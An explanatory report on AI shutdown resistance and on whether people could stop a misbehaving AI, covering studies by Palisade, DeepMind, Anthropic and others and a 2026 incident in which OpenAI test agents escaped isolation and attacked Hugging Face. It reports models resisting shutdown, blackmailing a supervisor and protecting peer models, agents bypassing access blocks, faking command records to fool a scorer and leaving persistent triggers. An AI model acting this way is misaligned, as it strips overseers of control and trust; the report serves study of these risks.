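The modest form depends most on why the remaining failures happen. If they come mainly from vague instructions, they should nearly vanish when people write clearer ones. If they come from training that rewards success, they should become more frequent as tasks get harder, even under an explicit ban. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same models easy, hard and impossible versions of many tasks, each with no rule, a vague rule or a clear ban. AISI's comparison of 60 runs with 2 covers only some of these conditions, for one model and one kind of temptation. If models obeyed a clear ban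 as reliably on impossible tasks as on easy ones, that would strongly support the view that AI will stay obedient.

Showing through testing that a model reliably follows instructions would also take a great many trials. If a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). A model that passes all 1,000 trials could therefore still fail about 0.3% of the time. Showing that a model breaks fewer than one instruction in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

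Only real use produces numbers like that, and it also avoids most of the problem of models recognising a test. Independent auditors could draw a random sample from the logs of agents at work and have people compare what the agents did with what their users asked for. They would need to check the actions as well as the written reasoning, which has become less revealing. They would also have to count how often each agent had an opportunity to overstep, so that an agent with no access to anything valuable isn't mistaken for a trustworthy one.

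## Do AI models accept being shut down?

An order to shut down is like any other instruction, except that an agent that obeys it can't finish its task. Most recent models obey such orders nearly every time if they can check who sent them. In 2025, however, several of the most capable models of the day usually prevented a shutdown in a simple test by Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Researchers still disagree about why. Contradictory instructions may have confused the models, or they may have been trying to finish their work, or they may have had some preference for staying on.

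The explanation matters for step 3 of the basic argument, which says an agent with unintended aims has reason to avoid correction. If the instructions were badly worded, people can write better ones. A preference for staying on would be harder to remove and could show up in situations nobody had tested.

### Palisade's maths test

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, January 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models.

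In each trial, a model worked through a short list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. The model could make the request and leave its task unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown and carry on. Only successful interference counted towards the resistance rate, so hesitating before complying did not raise it.

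*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had instructions to complete a task and nothing suggested that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

The more informative trials included an instruction to allow the shutdown. When this instruction was in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told to accept the shutdown even if that meant not finishing its task, and to 2% when it was told that this took priority over every other instruction.

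Schlatter and colleagues also found that models consistently obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. They call this surprising. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to do the opposite and follow the system prompt over the user's message when the two conflict.

The placement of the instruction may also explain why the figures for Grok 4 seem to contradict each other. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised the model's resistance from 93% to 97%, and the study's abstract gives 97% as the highest rate for any model explicitly told not to interfere. Thorstad's figures are much lower, but they are for instructions in the user's message, so the 97% probably comes from trials with the instruction in the system prompt.

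People often quote an older, smaller result as if it came from the same study. In Palisade's first report, from July 2025, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Nothing in those trials told o3 to allow a shutdown, so the 79% is how often it interfered by default, not how often it disobeyed an instruction.

### The reply from Google DeepMind

A model told to solve every problem and to accept a shutdown halfway through can't do both. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines how much of the resistance came from this conflict. The researchers built a close copy of Palisade's test and ran five versions of it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each. They counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, even if the model was only trying to hand in its answers early.

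| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

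With the clear wording, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also complied fully. Part of the improvement came from telling the models how to comply. Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by issuing no more commands, which was a failure under the strict count.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the researchers' explanation. In the second version, Gemini failed to comply immediately after the notice in 16% of 1,000 trials. Its reasoning in every one of these trials included the claim that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of them, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle, leaving only about 18 failures where it didn't.

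Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions of its own, which reduced resistance but did not end it. The Google DeepMind researchers ran Palisade's wordings in their own version of the test and confirmed that those wordings worked less well. Live Science reports that Palisade's researchers thought neither ambiguous instructions nor survival behaviour could fully explain the resistance.

An independent replication supports both teams' measurements. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project programme run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, ran Palisade's published code on o4-mini. With Palisade's instructions, the model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 trials, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own, larger set, a difference close to the limit of what chance would produce. With DeepMind's instructions, it resisted in none of 100, though the true rate could still be as high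 as about 3%. The replication covered only one model, but it shows that the effect of the wording doesn't depend on which laboratory runs the test.

### Confusion, survival and unfinished work

Ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance, since it fell sharply whenever anyone made the instructions clearer, but they don't explain all of it. Palisade's instructions in the BlueDot replication told o4-mini to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". Few people would find that ambiguous, yet the model still resisted in a noticeable share of trials. The system-prompt result also counts against this explanation, because a model that was unsure which instruction ranked higher should have obeyed more often when the instruction moved to a place with more authority.

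Wording that is clear to a person may be unclear to a model, as a defender could argue, but calling it "ambiguous" then means little more than that the model doesn't follow it.

A model that valued staying on for its own sake should resist shutdown after its task as well as during it. All three models that Google DeepMind tested complied every time once the task was finished, which is strong evidence against a robust survival drive in this setting. The test that warned of replacement is weaker evidence, because the researchers added the warning only to the clear wording, and Gemini already complied every time with that wording. Palisade's 2025 experiments used less effective wording, and there a warning that the model would never run again raised resistance in every model tested.

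Models could have a slight preference for continuing to run but set it aside when given a clear instruction. Role play in response to a dramatic warning would explain these results equally well. The DeepMind researchers accept that their results leave room for a mild preference, and they don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

The explanation that best fits the results is that models resist shutdown to finish their tasks. Post-training rewards models for completing tasks, so we would expect them to resist while a task is incomplete, comply once it is done, and comply earlier if the instructions make accepting shutdown part of the task. The models did all three. However, this explanation doesn't account for the system-prompt result, and Palisade had no explanation for it either.

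A reader and one of the researchers disagreed in the comments on DeepMind's post about whether this is reassuring. The reader argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is following the logic of instrumental convergence, and that its compliance with a clear instruction shows only that it currently gives instructions priority. The reader added that people could keep patching individual cases without ever covering all of them. The researcher distinguished between a model protecting a particular task because a shutdown would interrupt it and a model having a general tendency, acquired in training, to preserve itself. He thought the first was enough to explain the results. The reader answered that the general tendency needs no separate cause, because a model only has to notice that the same reasoning applies to many tasks.

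Both sides could be right about the experiments. They disagree about what will happen as agents take on longer projects, and they can't learn much about that from a test with a few maths problems.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's study that future AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The models weren't about to cause serious harm, the study used a single task, clearer instructions removed the behaviour, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance. The last reason is somewhat overstated, because o4-mini also resisted despite an instruction to accept the shutdown. The first is the most important, because a model that puts a maths exercise ahead of a shutdown might behave quite differently if continuing would kill someone, and we can't learn whether it would from a test in which continuing harms no one.

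### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's 2025 study of 16 models put much more at stake. In the original version, an agent read fictional company emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that the same supervisor was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 usually responded with blackmail. Anthropic then put models from other companies in the same position, and Fortune (2025) gave the rates for five of the 16:

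| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Anthropic also tried explicitly telling models not to do harm. Some still resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic concluded that such instructions don't reliably prevent it. This is stronger evidence against the belief that AI models obey instructions than the maths test, where the best wording ended the resistance completely.

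Some models turned to blackmail when the only threat was replacement and their goals didn't conflict with the company's. Ambiguous instructions don't explain this well. The models may still have been acting partly to finish their work, since being replaced would have left it undone.

The main criticism of the study is that its prompts pushed the models towards this outcome. Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 found that earlier results of this kind came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). The DeepMind team added that companies almost never include such language in real prompts.

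The scenario also looks contrived, because the same mailbox contains both a threat to the agent and a secret about the person behind the threat. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply continue the story. However, Anthropic saw more misbehaviour when a model wrote that it believed the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the measured rates could be too low for a real company with the same emails, though very few companies would have them.

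### Models that protect other models

An agent can also interfere with the shutdown of a different model. In 2026, Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and colleagues at Berkeley and the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested seven models for this: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Fortune (2026) describes the study as a working paper.

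Each tested model had a job at a fictional AI company, either evaluating another model or managing that model's files. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody asked the tested model to prevent this, and Song told Kahn that the prompts contained none of the goal-stressing language DeepMind had criticised.

All seven models tested protected their peers at significant rates. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a peer with which it had a good history in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro showed all four kinds of misbehaviour tested, one of them in up to 97% of trials. In some trials, models worked dishonestly only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the rest, openly refused the task, called it unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

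Knowing of a peer also changed how models responded to being shut down. Gemini 3 Pro prevented its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it didn't.

Unfinished work can't explain these results, because a model that protected its peer was failing at its own task. Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict them either, since the peer's survival didn't help with the task. The researchers suggest that the models may have been playing a role or repeating patterns from their training text, that safety training may have taught them too broad an idea of harm, or that they may have a real motive to preserve other models. Song says her team doesn't know which is correct. Haiku's talk of ethics and appeals fits the explanation about harm particularly well.

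The set-up also produced some of the loyalty. Models learned about their relationship with the peer from documents the researchers had placed in the environment, and they protected the peer more strongly when those documents described a good working relationship. The company's name, OpenBrain, could also be a hint, because the leading AI company in the *AI 2027* scenario has the same name, and a model trained on text about that scenario might have recognised a familiar kind of story. However, all seven models gave some protection even to peers with which they had a bad history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often behaved the same way when the researchers ran the scenario in agent software that companies use.

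Anthropic has since run simulations on newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lists protecting another model as an example of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model follows its own motivation against a user's instructions. Anthropic presents these as case studies, which can show that a behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

### Orders to stop during ordinary coding work

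*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests shutdown in settings closer to most agents' work than maths problems with a shutdown notice or companies full of secrets. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted an order to stop and observed what a model did next. Two sets of recordings came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, which are standard tests of programming ability. The third, SWE-chat, came from real developers working with coding agents.

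The 63,000 tests covered every combination of 150 recordings (50 from each of three sets), six wordings of the order, ten points of interruption and seven models. The wordings ranged from a plain request to stop to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

An order to stop could also be a prompt injection, which an agent should ignore. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a tool for checking whether the order carried the operator's digital signature. With this tool, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

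The researchers also ran two smaller experiments without the tool. In one, they sent the same orders as plain text. In the other, they planted false orders in files that the agent read during its task, and the agent was supposed to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted order |
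|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 is the clearest case, ignoring nearly a quarter of the orders it couldn't check but none of those it could. It also ignored all but one of the planted orders. A model trying to keep running would have no reason to stop just because it could check the signature. Fable 5's behaviour looks like caution about forged orders, which developers can address by giving agents a reliable way to recognise their operator.

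The remaining failures had at least two causes. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% when the order came early in the recording to 2.9% when it came late, mostly because it called fewer of the late orders suspicious. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% for early orders to 6.1% for late ones. Claims that the task was nearly finished also became more common towards the end of the SWE-bench recordings. Kimi took the budget warning, which was an order to stop, as a reason to hurry, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

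Some agents confirmed that an order to stop was genuine and still didn't obey it. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of failures came after the agent had confirmed the order, or about 0.85% of all tests. These figures slightly overstate deliberate defiance, because in 18.5% of SWE-chat failures the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

Grok 4's 97% in Palisade's study and Grok 4.6's rate of 0.4% or less here do not show that xAI has solved the problem, because the two experiments measure different things. Palisade gave models the chance to interfere with a shutdown that was about to happen, while this study only asked them to stop. As Biyani and colleagues note, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the order would get a perfect score on their test. They add that they tested only goals that came from the recorded task, so their results are weak evidence about how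 a model with a hidden goal from training would behave.

### Motive and frequency

All of these experiments are good evidence about behaviour under particular conditions. Palisade's trials refute the claim that a model will always accept a shutdown when instructed to, and DeepMind's show that a change of wording can reduce the same model's failures from frequent to none in 1,000 trials. The evidence on motive is much weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour on whether each measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports self-preservation but has serious limitations. The rating isn't an estimate of how likely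 self-preservation is.

None of the 19 studies did well on how far their results apply outside the laboratory. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also warn that it probably includes too many striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

Better designs could separate some of the motives. DeepMind tested a threat of replacement during a task and an ordinary shutdown after one, but not a threat of replacement after a task. If a model still resisted then, neither unfinished work nor confusion over conflicting instructions could explain it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another approach. A model sees test scores for an AI system in use and for a better candidate, and has to decide whether to replace the existing system. It answers once as the existing system and once as the candidate.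 The scores are the same both times, so a model that rejects the replacement only when it would be the one replaced is favouring its own role. Even this test wouldn't show whether the model has a real preference or is playing a part.

The rates can't be read as frequencies in ordinary use, because the researchers arranged for the conflict to occur in every trial. How often agents resist in practice is

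P(resistance) = P(an order to stop) × P(resistance, given the order).

The experiments estimate only the last factor. Suppose one coding session in 100 includes an order to stop, and agents ignore 1.4% of those orders, as they did on SWE-chat. Then about 140 sessions in every million would include an ignored order. If orders to stop were a hundred times rarer, about one or two sessions per million would.

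The 1.4% may at least come from fairly realistic conditions. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to be a test. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, slightly below the 0.81 the judges gave transcripts of real use. But the models being tested may have noticed clues that the judges missed.

Outside the laboratory, Summer Yue's email agent kept deleting messages after she told it to stop. Companies that run coding agents could measure how often agents do this, because their logs record when a user interrupts an agent and what the agent does next. They could also compare interruptions early in a task with those near the end, when the unfinished-work explanation predicts that agents will fail to stop more often.

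## Could people switch off a misbehaving AI in time?

Any computer stops when it loses power, so in principle people can stop any AI system. President Trump seemed to claim more than that in September 2026, when he said that we "always have something to stop them", according to Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In practice a shutdown needs five things:

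1. Someone notices that the system is misbehaving.
2. Someone with the authority to stop it decides to do so.
3. They can reach every running copy.
4. The cost of stopping is bearable.
5. The system stays off.

The off-switch belief therefore depends on five conditions holding at once, just as the argument for loss of control depends on several. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, a shutdown would succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice the conditions aren't independent. Noticing the problem early helps with all the others, because there are fewer copies to find and less damage to undo. People can also fail at first and succeed later, as long as the first failure isn't a catastrophe. But all the steps together must take less time than the system needs to do serious harm.

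### Noticing: the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out a week after the attack had ended.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the collection of security challenges, without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public models. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they could all fetch software from one shared internal service, which they used to exchange messages and eventually to get out. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

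| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and left messages for one another | A team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the shared service | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt it, and testing resumed |
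| July 8 | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | |
| July 11–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI got an alert, began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

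Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

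Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 challenges, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got them.

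Hugging Face noticed the attack first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, said it didn't know which model was responsible, and reported finding no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's own alert on July 19 concerned activity inside its research systems, and staff connected it to the attack only when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

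OpenAI made no decision that ended the attack. Activity fell on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. OpenAI's alert came almost eight days after they first ran a command there.

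A sceptic can reply that this was an ordinary oversight. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true of this attack. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and learning what to look for, so the estimate is a poor guide to how soon the monitors would catch something unfamiliar.

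Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had faked the record of some of their commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Still, agents could use the same ability to hide misbehaviour from anyone who relies on such records. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

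### Noticing: the Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, nobody noticed until long after the agent had finished. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian government statistics portal denied it access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

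OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past agent activity after the Hugging Face attack. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that it had logged the breach by August 12. On September 10, twelve weeks after the breach, it emailed the agency that runs the portal. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

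Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

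An off switch would have been useless by then, because nothing was left to switch off. Reviewing old records is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

Companies can now buy tools that stop AI agents on their own networks. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells one that shuts down a misbehaving agent, prevents it from restarting and blocks its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objected that being able to stop an agent doesn't tell a company when to do so.

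### Deciding to stop

Twice before the Hugging Face attack, people at OpenAI noticed a problem, but the tests continued. The team that saw the messages and the internet access in late May did not stop them, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. On June 27, responders traced the suspicious activity to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. OpenAI could have stopped the tests, but people misjudged what they were seeing, or the information didn't reach anyone who could act on it.

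OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, the staff on call must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

False alarms make such rules hard to follow. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches all ten but also flags one in a thousand harmless tasks. The staff receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which 1% are real. At 30 minutes each, checking them takes about 505 hours, a full day's work for 63 people. The company would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Limiting the rule to the most severe alerts makes it practical, but then a dangerous task that looks only mildly odd can continue.

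Once they had understood the danger, developers did stop their systems in 2026:

- *July.* OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model behind the attack on July 25.
- *August.* OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned training runs stayed on hold after that, while smaller ones continued. They restarted on August 28.
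- *August.* Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- *September.* OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

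OpenAI wrote that its August measures came at significant cost and delayed its research, so these measures are good evidence that a developer can stop despite competition. But each pause came after an incident, lasted weeks at most, and affected training and testing. The companies' products stayed on sale, so nobody had to switch off a system that millions of people were using.

Before OpenAI resumed training on October 1, it had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found, and that none gave agents an easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. On October 22, METR and Redwood published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI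 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Outside the laboratories, it is often unclear who has the authority to stop an AI system. In *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide to stop an AI built into office software. If each waits for the other to act, they could lose the hours in which stopping the system would still prevent harm.

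### Reaching every copy

Even a developer with full control of its own computers can overlook a copy. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using a model from the research model's family was shut down. On July 29, they found another version of the research model running and stopped it.

An agent's actions can also continue in other systems after the agent is stopped. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction, which may still go through after the agent that sent it is shut down. According to the article, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and the computers running their models.

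The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, but some copies could still be stopped. The most capable models need expensive servers, often in data centres whose owners can disconnect them. But someone would have to find each copy and persuade or compel its operator to shut it down, possibly in many countries at once. OpenAI expects open models to soon be about as capable as the Hugging Face attackers.

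Open weights also helped the defenders in that case. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. If every model had a central off switch, models would be easier to control, but the victims of an attack could lose their tools when they needed them.

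If a misbehaving AI could spread by itself, people would find it much harder to reach every copy and switch it off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the separate skills this would require, such as getting money, renting computers and copying a model's weights. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that the success rate on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests use simplified, controlled environments, and AISI thought that models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

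A model can do well on separate skills and still fail to spread. Roughly speaking, if self-replication takes six steps and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all six in about 5% of attempts (0.6⁶). Real defences would lower that further. But a model that can make a thousand attempts needs only one to work, and the models AISI tested are now more than a year old. The rise in AISI's test results from 5% to 60% is a better reason for concern than the 60% itself.

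The research organisation RAND examined what governments could do if an AI had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three last resorts:

- *Destroying electronics with nuclear explosions at high altitude.* The electromagnetic pulse would also wreck power grids and other equipment that people need to survive, and it might miss some of the computers running the AI.
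- *Shutting down the internet.* No single body controls it, and engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail.
- *Releasing another AI to hunt the first one or take over its computing resources.* People might then have two systems they can't control.

RAND found serious problems with all three. Its scenario is extreme, and nothing like it has happened, but the analysis refutes the belief that people could always switch off an AI. Any computer can lose power, but cutting the power to all of them would itself be a catastrophe.

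### Bearing the cost

A company that suspects its AI system is misbehaving should stop it if the probability that the suspicion is right is greater than the cost of stopping divided by the harm that stopping would prevent. Suppose the harm would be $1 billion. If stopping costs $1 million, the company should stop the system once the probability exceeds 0.1%. If customers have come to depend on the system and stopping costs $100 million, the threshold rises to 10%. At that cost, if four-fifths of the harm would fall on other people, a company that considers only its own losses will wait until the probability exceeds 50%.

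Greater dependence on AI therefore makes people slower to switch it off, even if the switch works. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one.

People can also depend on a model emotionally. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT six months later, in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI would probably have been firmer in an emergency. But GPT-4o was also easy to give up, since a newer model could do nearly everything it did.

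*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose the ability to stop AI without any system resisting them. The argument runs:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
2. AI gradually takes over these roles, because anyone who refuses to use it falls behind competitors who do.
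3. Institutions then have less need of people and less reason to serve their interests.
4. The changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn their money from AI can use it to influence the laws that might restrict them.

In such a world, people could still have the legal right to turn the systems off, but nobody could use it without cutting off food supplies, wages and public services. The checkpoints argument assumes that people can intervene at each stage, but here intervening becomes more disruptive with each one.

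The third step of the argument is the weakest. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments serve them well because they vote. If people keep their votes and property, they may keep much of their influence even when they aren't needed as workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect those protections to weaken too, but they describe how this could happen without estimating how likely it is. One early sign would be that hospitals, banks and governments can no longer do their essential work for a week without AI.

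### Keeping it off

On July 5, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the shared service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt service no longer contained the old message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents were back on the internet and had started a new board.

Some agents also set up automatic triggers that sent information to the board after their own runs had ended. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found secret keys that the earlier activity had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created when they cleaned up on July 20.

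The later agents found what the earlier ones had left, as happened in AISI's incident with the abandoned accounts, and none of this required a model to resist its own shutdown. To keep a system off, people therefore have to remove its accounts, keys, stored messages and scheduled jobs, and fix whatever caused the trouble, before they start a similar one.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Among other things, the person in charge must be able to use a "stop" button or a similar procedure to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. A system can stop without being safe, as when a self-driving car loses power on a motorway.

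These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it doesn't mention a stop button.

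Other governments are still debating the question. In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". California's governor has asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs and on independent checks that they work. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. As the headline suggests, a national switch does little to stop systems that run in another country.

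A duty to have a stop function mainly helps with the third condition, and only for copies that the developer or operator controls. OpenAI could already stop its agents in June, so a law requiring that ability would have changed nothing. Rules about monitoring, reporting deadlines and who must act on an alert would have helped more.

### A convincing shutdown drill

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations run a "stand-down drill" before giving agents access to their systems. They would order the agents to stop, then check that they have no remaining access or activity. The drill has to include agents working as a team, because 1,200 supposedly separate agents cooperated in July.

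It would be easy to pass a weak version of this. An engineer announces the drill, stops a few idle agents and watches the dashboard go quiet. This shows only that the stop command works. A convincing drill would have to show much more:

- *The staff notice without a warning.* Testers secretly introduce a harmless agent that imitates the early signs of misbehaviour, and measure how long it takes for someone to raise the alarm. Some drills should take place at weekends, since the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday.
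- *The person on duty can stop the system.* That person doesn't know it is a drill and has to decide with incomplete information, as the staff did on June 27.
- *No copy is still running.* Outside inspectors compare the company's list of copies with independent records of which chips are busy and what is using the network.
- *The organisation can manage without the system.* Real services switch to a backup for long enough to reveal what breaks.
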